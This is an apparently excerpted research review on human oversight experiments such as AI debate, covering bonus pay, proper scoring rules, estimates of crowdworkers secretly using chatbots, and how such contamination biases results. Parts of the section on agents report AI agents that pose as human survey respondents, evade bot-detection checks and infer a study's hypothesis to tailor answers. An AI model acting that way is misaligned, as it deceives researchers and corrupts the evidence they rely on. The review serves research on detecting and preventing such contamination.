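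Money seems to help most when a task depends mainly on attention. In one study, people had to remember 28 checks an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned 10 cents per item, with a prize for the top five, worked about three minutes longer than those on flat pay and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When people only had to recognise the items on a list, this incentive pay made little difference (16.3 compared with 15.8).

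Judging a debate requires both attention and reasoning. A bonus might help judges notice clear arguments, which they often missed in Michael's experiment. A bonus is less likely to help a judge who has read everything and still can't see what is wrong with a clever argument.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very large bonuses help with hard reasoning (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023). They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 percent of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6 percent of healthy women. Participants estimated the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The answer is about 8 percent, but most people guess much higher.

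Some students could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a typical month's income for them. The larger bonus made students spend about 40 percent longer on the problems, but they made about as many errors as the small-bonus group in five of the six types of task. The exception was a set of questions with tempting wrong answers that people can often correct by thinking again. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by 25 percent and the large one to improve it by another 25 percent.

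A bonus can also make people worse at using good advice. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which students predicted from a list of grades who had won honours. They had a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time, and the researchers warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid students mostly followed it and got 66 percent right. Students who earned 10 cents per correct prediction relied more on their own judgment and got 63 percent right.

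Recchia's participants were in a similar position. Their final accuracy was 71 percent, slightly below the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting their adviser's original answer. A bonus for accuracy could encourage such people to check the adviser more carefully, or just to overrule it more often. To distinguish between these effects in an oversight study, researchers should report separately how often participants accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones.

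Practice may be a better use of the money than higher stakes. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate by Smith and Walker that, in one kind of auction experiment, one session of experience brought bids as close to the theoretical prediction as raising the stakes tenfold did. Judging debates is a different skill, but a paid practice session with feedback is easy to try.

### Do people understand scoring rules?

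A proper scoring rule works only if people respond to it as the mathematics assumes. Many people dislike risk, so if their pay depends directly on their score, they may state a probability closer to 50 percent than their actual estimate to make their earnings more predictable.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes a way to stop people's dislike of risk from distorting the probabilities they report. The stated probability determines a person's chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should tell the truth.

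Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule with students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told participants the probability that a computer would choose a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked how likely red was, so participants only had to repeat the number. Their answer determined their chance of winning $8.

| Stated probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance if red is really 80% likely |
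|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When participants could see their chance of winning for each possible answer, 41.5 percent of their answers were false, compared with 21.7 percent when the researchers said only that accurate answers gave the best chance of winning. With the detailed information, false answers also tended towards 50 percent, and several participants explained that they liked the guaranteed 75 percent chance of winning. A false answer also barely lowered the chance of winning, since someone who said 70 percent instead of 80 lost only one percentage point.

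This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had found men were more overconfident than women about their rank in a competition. They found the same gap when they withheld the details of the scoring rule, but not when they told participants the details. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data.

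Danz's rule is based on squared errors, and people may not respond to a logarithmic score in the same way. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely, but small lies still lose few points. A judge who is 80 percent confident in an answer and reports 70 percent loses 0.037 points on average, less than the penalty for one extra round in Michael's experiment. The software in that experiment also showed judges the score they would get if either answer was right, much like the information that misled Danz's participants. However, judges in debates between humans were underconfident when they stated less than 90 percent and overconfident above that, which doesn't fit a simple pull towards 50 percent.

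It seems best to tell participants in plain words that an honest probability gives them the best expected score, and to offer the formula to anyone who asks. Danz and colleagues withheld the details from 60 people, and only one asked to see them afterwards. Researchers can also check whether their participants understand the scheme by including a few questions, like the one about the urns, to which they know the honest answer.

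### When a bonus rewards cheating

Any payment for accuracy also rewards participants for secretly using a language model, if the model is more accurate than they are. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, including beliefs they copied from a chatbot.

A participant who cares only about money would cheat when

bonus × gain in accuracy + value of time saved > chance of detection × loss if caught.

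Suppose a study pays £12 for 20 questions that take an hour. A participant would get 60 percent right alone and 90 percent with a model, which would also save half an hour, worth £6. The researchers are considering a bonus of 50p per correct answer. Someone they catch would lose all pay for the study and suffer damage to their standing on the platform, which the participant values at £18. (All these numbers are invented.)

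Without the bonus, the participant gains £6 by cheating and risks £30, so cheating pays unless the chance of detection is above 20 percent. With the bonus, six more correct answers are worth £3, so the gain rises to £9. The possible loss also rises, to £39, because a participant caught cheating forfeits £9 in bonuses. Cheating then pays unless the chance of detection is above 23 percent.

That small change understates the temptation to cheat when detection is unlikely. If the researchers catch one cheat in ten, cheating is worth £3.00 on average without the bonus and £5.10 with it. Crowdworkers may reasonably expect to be caught even less often, since the researchers in Hauser's data refused to pay for only 0.5 percent of submissions.

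In this example, time matters more than the bonus. Crowdwork platforms usually pay a fixed amount per study, so anyone who finishes early can start another. If participants have to stay for a fixed one-hour session, they no longer gain the £6 from finishing early. Cheating then gains them nothing unless there is a bonus, in which case they gain £3 and risk £39, so an 8 percent chance of detection is enough to deter them. A fixed session may bore people who finish early, but it removes the reason to rush.

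The inequality describes the financial temptation to cheat, but it can't be used to predict how many people will. Plenty of people wouldn't cheat even if it paid, and others might cheat just to avoid thinking. One of Recchia's participants broke the rules by asking an outside source. The researchers mention this in their review of the 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong, so they could have missed similar cases among the other 696.

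For crowdworkers at home, the safest choice is probably a decent flat fee with no bonus for accuracy, at least when a language model could answer the questions. The evidence from economics suggests that this loses little accuracy on hard questions, and Bowman's annotators worked carefully without such a bonus. Researchers can still ask for probabilities and show people their scores after the study. Bonuses make more sense in supervised sessions, or for questions on which a model would do no better than the participant. A researcher who is unsure could offer the bonus to a random half of the participants in a pilot study, then compare the two groups' accuracy and signs of language-model use, since a bonus could raise accuracy by encouraging cheating.

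## How often do online participants secretly use language models?

Published estimates run from 1 percent to almost half, and Xu and Malkin flagged over 80 percent of their Mechanical Turk participants. These figures often measure different things. Some researchers counted people who had ever used a language model in a study, some counted answers that a model had helped with, and others looked for AI systems that complete studies with no person answering.

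In hidden assistance, a human participant asks a model for help with some or all of the answers. An *agent respondent* is an AI system that completes a whole study in place of a person. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent. In the simpler case, a person joins a study and hands the link to an agent. In the harder case, agents operate inside a survey platform without a person, so their accounts must pass the platform's checks and build up a believable record over many studies. An agent that can finish one survey may still be unable to do this.

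Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, also distinguish partial use of a model from handing over the whole study, but they place the two on a spectrum with no sharp line between them. Someone who has a chatbot translate the instructions is near one end, and someone who lets an agent do everything except the puzzles meant to stop bots is near the other. They also describe an effect that can't be measured by counting AI-assisted answers. In this effect, called spillover, people behave differently because they *expect* AI to be involved. For example, a participant might cooperate less with a partner they suspect of being a chatbot, even if the partner is human.

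The most useful figure for an experiment on human judgment is the *contamination rate*, the share of a study's responses that participants produced with hidden assistance. Few researchers have measured exactly this, partly because they often don't know whether a study allowed participants to use AI.

### A task that invited help

The best-known early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words each. They had 46 summaries after removing duplicates.

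The researchers couldn't see whether a worker had used ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier to distinguish its writing from human writing. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The AI examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT generated from the workers' instructions. The classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on examples that weren't used in training. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

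The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written, so the estimate depends on the cut-off researchers choose. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46 percent) have a probability above 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) have one above 98 percent. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent reflects these two cut-offs, not the margin of error. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be as low as 20 percent using the stricter cut-off or as high as 61 percent using the looser one.

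The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter cut-off. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, since many workers pasted parts of the original abstract and rearranged them. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, and the classifier labelled 10 of those as AI-written. These results support the estimate, although some workers may have written their summaries in another program and pasted them in.

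The classifier's 99 percent accuracy may not hold for text from real workers. It could have missed workers who rewrote ChatGPT's answer or used a different model, because their text would have differed from the training examples.

Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers to summarize abstracts, a task they deliberately picked because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. A worker could paste the instructions and the abstract into ChatGPT and paste back the result. The researchers estimated that writing a summary without AI took about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who finished in one minute with ChatGPT would earn $60 an hour. The instructions warned that the researchers would inspect some of the summaries but didn't mention AI, so some workers may not have thought they were breaking a rule.

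In a later experiment, some of the same researchers estimated language model use at about 30 percent on a summarising task on Prolific, so Mechanical Turk's poor data quality can't be the whole explanation. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

### What participants admit

Another approach is to ask participants. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34 percent of participants from an online research platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Gaskell's *AI in Surveys*, a blog post about the study, the sample was about 800 Prolific users. Most of those who had used AI said they did so only occasionally, usually for help expressing their thoughts, and fewer than 10 percent reported frequent use.

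The 34 percent is the share of participants who have ever used a language model on a study, not the share of submissions that involved one. A person who has used ChatGPT on one study out of a hundred counts fully towards it, although their other 99 submissions are unaided.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) and got a much lower figure. Of the roughly 500 workers they asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study.

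People may not want to admit this, so the researchers gave everyone else a *list experiment*, a method for asking about embarrassing behaviour without learning any individual's answer. Each person reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true. A randomly chosen half get an extra statement about having used AI. Suppose that people with the short list report 1.20 true statements on average and people with the long list report 1.34 (invented figures). The difference of 0.14 means that about 14 percent of people with the long list counted the extra statement.

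The real list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, with an uncertainty range of 9.7 to 18.7 percent. The difference from the direct question's result could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that privacy made people more willing to admit using AI.

It isn't clear why one survey found 34 percent and the other 11 to 14 percent. Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about open-ended questions, which may have reminded people of occasions they had forgotten. The surveys also recruited different people at different times. Either way, chat records suggest that self-reports miss a lot of language model use.

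### Matching chat histories to study records

Sehgal and colleagues also observed AI use directly. In an earlier, unrelated study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The researchers invited them to upload their Prolific records, which show when each study started and ended. Of the 425 who uploaded them, 408 had usable records, covering December 2022 to February 2026. Those 408 workers had made 712,930 submissions, an average of about 1,750 each, to more than 127,000 studies.

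The researchers first looked for ChatGPT messages that a worker had sent between the start and end of a study. Of the submissions, 12,564 (1.8 percent) had at least one such message. Some of these messages were irrelevant, since a person might ask about a recipe while a survey is open in another window. The researchers therefore used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of the study. Explanations of the instructions didn't count, nor did grammar corrections to an answer the worker had already written. The lead author checked 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and agreed with the model's classification on 88.

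By this measure, ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent of the total, with an uncertainty range of 0.72 to 1.32 percent. The rate did not detectably change over more than three years.

Yet 68 percent of the 408 workers had received such help at least once. The two figures are compatible because these workers had done so many studies. Someone who used ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand, at random, would have an 83 percent chance of using it at least once in 1,750. Only 13.5 percent of the workers had help on at least 2 percent of their submissions.

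The 68 percent figure is also more sensitive to the classifier's mistakes than the 1 percent figure. If the classifier wrongly flags some submissions and misses about as many others, the overall rate stays roughly right. But a single wrongly flagged submission is enough to count a worker who never used ChatGPT as one who did.

Even so, the gap between what workers did and what they admitted is large. About 63 percent of Prolific workers in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 percent of those have used it on a study, then at least 43 percent of all workers have, three or four times as many as admitted it. Part of the difference may come from the 408 donors being especially experienced, and people may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier.

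The 21 workers with the most ChatGPT-assisted submissions, 5 percent of the group, made 64 percent of all such submissions. Removing these workers would cut the overall rate of assisted submissions from 1.00 to 0.40 percent. The published figures imply that they had made roughly 3,900 submissions each and used ChatGPT on about 5.5 percent of them. Even the heaviest users therefore appear to have completed the great majority of their studies without it, and they may have used it mainly when a study was tedious or hard.

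Assistance was usually brief. In 40 percent of the assisted submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT a single message. In the rest, the time from the first message to the last took up a median of 29 percent of the study. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, reading or reasoning, a similar share involved opinions or personal matters, and some involved both. Workers got help with a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer in 53 percent of the assisted submissions, although Rothschild and colleagues describe assistance as typical of open-ended questions.

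Researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions that they approved or rejected, compared with 99.7 percent of the others. Sehgal and colleagues also read 73 conversations that the classifier had marked as showing an explicit ban on AI, and confirmed the ban in 61. The worker withdrew from the study in one of these cases, and researchers paid in the other 60, though they may not have noticed the violations. There were probably more violations, because a ban shows up in a chat history only if the worker shares the instructions with ChatGPT.

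### What the 1 percent leaves out

The study covers only one platform, which has better data than most. It also covers only ChatGPT, although 76 percent of the donors used at least one other AI service more than once a month. If they used Claude or Gemini on some studies, the true rate is higher.

Other choices could make the rate too high for Prolific as a whole. All the donors used ChatGPT every week, while over a third of Prolific workers don't. If those workers never use AI on studies and make as many submissions as the rest, the overall rate for ChatGPT would be about 0.63 percent. The count also includes help that a study allowed or required, not just hidden help, because Sehgal and colleagues usually didn't know a study's rules. They also couldn't see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote.

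Counting only completed studies might give a higher rate. The total includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, and some of these would have ended before there was much to ask ChatGPT about. The main analysis also left out submissions longer than two hours, because a study left open all day could overlap with unrelated conversations.

Finally, people who donate their chat histories may have less to hide than people who refuse. Workers donated their histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had no obvious reason to delete particular conversations. Those who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. This makes selective hiding less likely, but we still don't know what the people who never donated were doing.

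It is hard to say whether the 1 percent is too high or too low for Prolific overall, as Sehgal and colleagues also conclude.

### The dispute over agents

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent that could take surveys while posing as a person. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the agent evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time, and Westwood argued that researchers could no longer trust that survey responses came from real people.

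This was strong evidence that an agent can pass the usual checks within a survey, but it did not show how many agents take part in real studies. Leib Litman of CloudResearch, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, compared sending an agent to your own survey to taking money from a piggy bank, and getting one into a survey on a commercial platform to robbing a bank vault. Westwood acknowledged that the most common fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money.

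In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended the warning from surveys to behavioural experiments. They thought that unusual patterns in response times suggested bots in one of their own Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) compared the data with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the concern was unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team conceded that the patterns did not prove bots had taken part. They maintained their broader warning and supported it with videos of bots completing three typical kinds of experiment.

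Westwood and Samuel Frederick also replied to Van der Stigchel's team in 2026, claiming that AI contamination of surveys was "real and substantial". They had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI. Sehgal and colleagues cite an assistance rate of 4.4 percent from this reply. Typing speed and pasting can indicate an agent, but they can also indicate a person copying an answer from a chatbot, so the audit doesn't show that agents were common.

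Rothschild and colleagues objected that the two articles confused AI assistance with AI agents. They also pointed out that Westwood had withheld the code for his agent, and that Westwood and Frederick had not published their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. Without these, other researchers can't tell whether the reported rate reflects real AI use or a fault in the method.

They also argued that the rate was probably inflated because Westwood and Frederick showed no sign of having first used known methods to discourage and filter out AI use. This seems less persuasive, because the rate without precautions is what researchers who take none need to know, and it tells other researchers how much AI use their precautions have to address.

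Rothschild's team had a stake in the matter, since one of the five, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the articles they were criticising, rejected their reply in May 2026. They then posted it online unchanged, with these facts on the first page. The posted version gives no reasons for the rejection, so the rejection is weak evidence about who is right.

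For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the largest search for agents, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms. Their tool flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents, but no more than 1 percent on any other platform. Even the flagged Mechanical Turk responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots, which answer badly, than those of AI agents. When the researchers had real AI agents take the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

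Prolific paid for this study and built the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a pilot test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by five kinds of AI agent and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The test doesn't show whether the tool would catch other kinds of agent. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, objected that outsiders can't test the tool because Prolific hasn't released it. Rothschild's team had made much the same complaint about Westwood's code. The study recruited only people with high approval ratings, so its results may not apply to less selective samples.

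*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check. The researchers tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people in person and on several agents, then kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. They counted anyone who failed any of the five as a possible agent.

| Source | Failed at least one of five tests | Failed the typing test |
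|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 37.0% |

The 6 percent on Prolific was only 12 people out of 200, and the difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. People who pasted text or looked up answers might also fail, so these figures aren't counts of agents. That may explain why the rates are higher than in Gordon's study, which used a tool designed specifically to detect agents.

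Both studies could have missed very good agents. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely at present. Specialists who did not know the tests failed to build an agent that passed them. One who knew the tests in full succeeded, but the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood's agent cost only about five cents a survey, though it had not faced these tests. The cost argument will also weaken if AI systems get cheaper, or in studies that pay much more per minute.

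Agent respondents seem to be rare on Prolific for now. This is only weak evidence that hidden assistance is rare too, because Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may not detect people who only use a model to improve their own answers.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Counted | Setting | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries | One writing task on Mechanical Turk | Text classifier and keystrokes | 33 to 46% |
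| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who had ever used AI | Open-ended survey questions | Self-report | 34% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | People who had ever used AI | Any study on Prolific | Self-report | 11 to 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | People who had ever used ChatGPT | Any study on Prolific, weekly ChatGPT users | Direct observation | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Submissions | Any study on Prolific, weekly ChatGPT users | Direct observation | 1% |
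| Gordon and colleagues | Possible agents | One survey on ten platforms | Prolific's tool | 11 to 16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |

The rows about people who had *ever* used AI cover all the studies a person has taken part in. Those figures can be very high even when almost every individual answer is unaided, so they aren't comparable with the rows about summaries or submissions.

Nearly every worker in Veselovsky's study wrote only one summary, so the unit of counting can't explain the gap between its 33 to 46 percent and Sehgal's 1 percent. The most likely explanation is the task. Veselovsky's figure comes from a single writing job that the researchers chose because ChatGPT could do it easily. Sehgal's is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and ChatGPT would have been little help in many of them. The platforms also differed, but the later estimate of about 30 percent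 on Prolific suggests that the task mattered more.

Methods explain some of the remaining differences, particularly when researchers have to infer AI use from behaviour. In a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla's team, 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. A 2025 preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, described evident AI involvement in up to 45 percent of submissions. The published version by Rilla and colleagues more cautiously called the copying and pasting a sign of *potential* cases. People also copy text to save a draft or look up a word. In the main study, after the researchers blocked pasting and added other protections, 4.7 percent tried to copy or paste.

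### Why oversight studies may have a higher rate

Sehgal's results suggest that 1 percent is too low an estimate of the contamination rate for a debate experiment on Prolific. Workers were more likely to use assistance when a study was longer and when it paid better. Both effects remained after the researchers adjusted each for the other and for how much the worker used ChatGPT.

Oversight experiments tend to be long and well paid. Recchia's sessions took about 65 minutes and paid far more than a short survey does. Length alone could considerably raise the chance that a worker uses ChatGPT. If that chance were 1 percent in each ten minutes, the chance of using it at least once in 65 minutes would be about 6 percent.

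A low average can also hide a high rate in a small group of studies. In an invented example, 95 percent of submissions are to short surveys, where 0.5 percent involve ChatGPT, and the other 5 percent are to long, difficult studies, where 10.5 percent do. The overall rate would still be 1 percent. Sehgal and colleagues report no separate rate for long studies with hard questions, so readers can't get the right figure for an oversight experiment from their data.

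The questions add to the temptation because researchers choose ones that participants can't easily answer. Gordon and colleagues found signs of language-model use particularly on difficult or open-ended items. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that contamination varies across research settings, with reported use approaching a third in crowdwork that involves a lot of text. A judge in a debate can paste the whole transcript into a chatbot and ask which side is right. Limiting answers to A or B doesn't prevent this, since about half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal's data included answers of that kind.

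Some features of oversight experiments could instead make secret use less likely. People who find a debate interesting may want to decide for themselves, and those who already have a model to question may see less need for another. But there is little direct evidence. Even in Hong's supervised laboratory, about 5 percent of the control group admitted occasional use.

No one has measured the rate in oversight experiments, so anything from 1 percent to the 30 percent estimated for summarising on Prolific seems possible. In a study with 200 judges, that range would mean between 2 and 60 contaminated responses.

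## What does hidden language-model use do to an experiment's result?

Sixty contaminated responses among 200 could ruin a study or barely affect it, depending on who gave them and what the researchers are comparing. In the simplest case, one group gets help and the other should work alone, but some people in the second group secretly get equally good help.

Suppose people working alone score u on average and the help adds d points. If a share c of the unaided group secretly gets the full benefit, that group averages

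(1 − c)u + c(u + d) = u + cd.

The group with the official help averages u + d, so the researchers measure a benefit of

(u + d) − (u + cd) = (1 − c)d.

The sample size needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)².

| Share of the unaided group with hidden help | Share of the true effect that researchers measure | Extra participants needed |
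|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2% |
| 5% | 95% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 23% |
| 15% | 85% | 38% |
| 30% | 70% | 104% |

The formula matches a simulation in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026). Sehgal and colleagues report that 10 percent assistance shrank the simulated effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. A study that needed 100 people per group for 80 percent power would then need 123.

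Asher and colleagues put the increase in sample size higher, at up to 30 percent. The formula may give a lower figure because it doesn't account for hidden help changing the spread of scores. Participants whose keystrokes suggested outside help scored up to 1.5 standard deviations above the rest, enough to lift an average person above 93 percent of the others. A small cluster of very high scores widens the spread, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect.

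### When the chatbot is better than the help being tested

In an oversight experiment, the hidden help may be better than the help being tested. Suppose judges are right 50 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time after reading a debate, while an outside chatbot is right 80 percent of the time. (These figures and the variations on them below are invented.) If 15 percent of the unaided judges copy the chatbot, their group scores 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 80 = 54.5 percent. The measured benefit of debate then falls from 20 points to 15.5, rather than to the 17 given by the simple formula.

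With 93 judges in each group, the researchers would have had 80 percent power to detect the true benefit. They have only about 59 percent power to detect the smaller benefit, and would need 153 judges per group to reach 80 percent power.

A method with a small benefit can even look harmful. Suppose debate raised accuracy only from 50 to 55 percent, and 20 percent of the unaided judges copied a chatbot that was right 80 percent of the time. The unaided group would then score 56 percent, one point higher than the debate group. Better chatbots make this problem worse even if no more people cheat, because copying raises each cheater's score by more.

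These calculations assume that a cheating judge copies every answer. Sehgal's data suggest that workers usually ask ChatGPT about only part of a study. If the 15 percent copied a quarter of their answers, the measured benefit of debate would be 18.9 points, close to the true 20. The measured benefit would be smaller if they used ChatGPT only on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

What participants ask the model to do also matters. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes help that shapes how a person arrives at an answer from help that changes only the answer's wording. A judge who has a chatbot polish a written explanation has still made the judgment alone.

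### When both groups cheat

People who take part from home can usually secretly use a chatbot, whichever group they are in. This pulls each group's average towards the chatbot's own score, so the measured benefit depends on how many people in each group cheat.

| Who copies the chatbot | Unaided judges | Judges with debate | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 15% of the unaided judges | 54.5% | 70% | 15.5 points |
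| 15% of both groups | 54.5% | 71.5% | 17 points |
| 5% of the unaided judges, 30% of those with debate | 51.5% | 73% | 21.5 points |

When the same share of both groups cheats, the measured benefit of debate shrinks by exactly that share, however good the chatbot is. When the debate group cheats much more, the experiment overstates the benefit. This could easily happen, because judges in a debate have a long transcript to read and Sehgal's team found more assistance in longer studies. Debate could then appear to help even if it was useless. If debate left accuracy at 50 percent, but 20 percent of the debate judges and 5 percent of the others copied a chatbot that was right 80 percent of the time, the debate group would score 56 percent and the other group 51.5 percent.

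Comparing people's answers before and after a debate doesn't rule out hidden chatbot use, because a judge who guesses first and then consults a chatbot while reading will appear to have learned from the debate. Carro's debate judges improved by 16 points, and cheating could explain some of that gain. But the participants who questioned a consultant could have cheated too, and they didn't improve. This makes cheating a less likely explanation, though the debate judges had a finished transcript, which is easier to paste into a chatbot than a live conversation.

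### Opinions and ratings

Opinion questions have no right answer, so researchers can't use a chatbot's accuracy to predict which way it will push the results. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that an assistance rate of 4.4 percent would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. If the result is a simple average of all answers, the averages of the assisted and unassisted answers would have to differ by about 52 points (2.3 ÷ 0.044) to produce that shift. This is possible if people are split on a question and chatbots nearly always give the same answer. With the same gap, an assistance rate of 1 percent would move the result by about half a point.

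Zhang and colleagues found a shift in real data when they asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test for AI agents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. However, they may have removed some sincere human opinions, because people who see nothing wrong with using AI are probably more likely to use it.

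AI agents can also exaggerate an effect. The magazine QS Insights reports that some agents have inferred a study's hypothesis and adjusted their answers to fit it. In an oversight study, this would be a particular problem for questions such as "How useful was the debate?", where the answer the researchers hope for is easy to guess.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that answers written with language models were high in quality but similar to each other. Rilla and colleagues warn that such answers can hide real differences between people or inflate effects.

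Hidden language-model use can inflate Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers. If the gap is 5 points and the spread is 20, d is 0.25. If uniform answers from a language model reduce the spread to 16 without changing the gap, d rises to 0.31, although the treatment works no better. But if the uniform answers are far from the human average, like the high scores in Asher's data, they widen the spread and make d smaller.

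People who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 65 percent of the time. If two of them copy the same chatbot, the majority vote is always the chatbot's answer. If 30 judges copy one chatbot's answer to a question, they contribute one opinion, but a standard statistical test counts them as 30 independent opinions, so the result looks more certain than it is. The judges also agree with each other perfectly, which researchers might mistake for careful work.

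### Human baselines that are too high

Hidden assistance also pulls a human baseline towards the chatbot's score. Skilled non-experts once scored 34 percent on GPQA. If researchers repeated the test with similar people today, and a tenth of them copied answers from a model that scores 96 percent, the baseline would be about 40 percent. A weaker model that scored 37 percent would then appear to do worse than skilled non-experts, even though it does better than they do without help.

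Selecting the most informative responses could worsen the problem by favouring those written with a language model. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use language models, the workers' summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

These errors are especially worrying in studies of dangerous capabilities because they make AI look safer than it is. An inflated human baseline makes a model look less capable by comparison, and a contaminated control group makes access to the model look less useful.

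### How a laboratory trial kept its control group away from AI

Hong and colleagues faced this risk when they tested whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the control group, which had only the internet. If many people in the control group had secretly used AI, this result would be weak evidence that language models don't help.

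The researchers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could use the study's laptops and phones only during the four-hour sessions. They could read online forums but not post, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that no one outside could help. The two groups worked in separate spaces. The researchers also banned studying for the tasks at home, where they could not block anything.

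Monitoring software recorded only what participants did on the study's devices, so the researchers had to ask them about AI use elsewhere. Of the 76 people in the control group, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, 2 had used one once, 2 had used one in up to a quarter of sessions, and 7 gave no answer. If the people who answered told the truth, between 5 and 14 percent of the group had used AI, depending on how many of the 7 who didn't answer had used it.

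Some people in the other group hardly used the AI they were given. Two of the 77 left within 48 hours without opening a language model, and the rest used anywhere from almost no *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, to 1.4 million.

### Analysis by assigned group

Hong and colleagues used *intention-to-treat* analysis for their main result, comparing all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This keeps the two groups as similar as random assignment made them, but it measures the effect of *offering* people language models, which may be smaller than the effect of using them.

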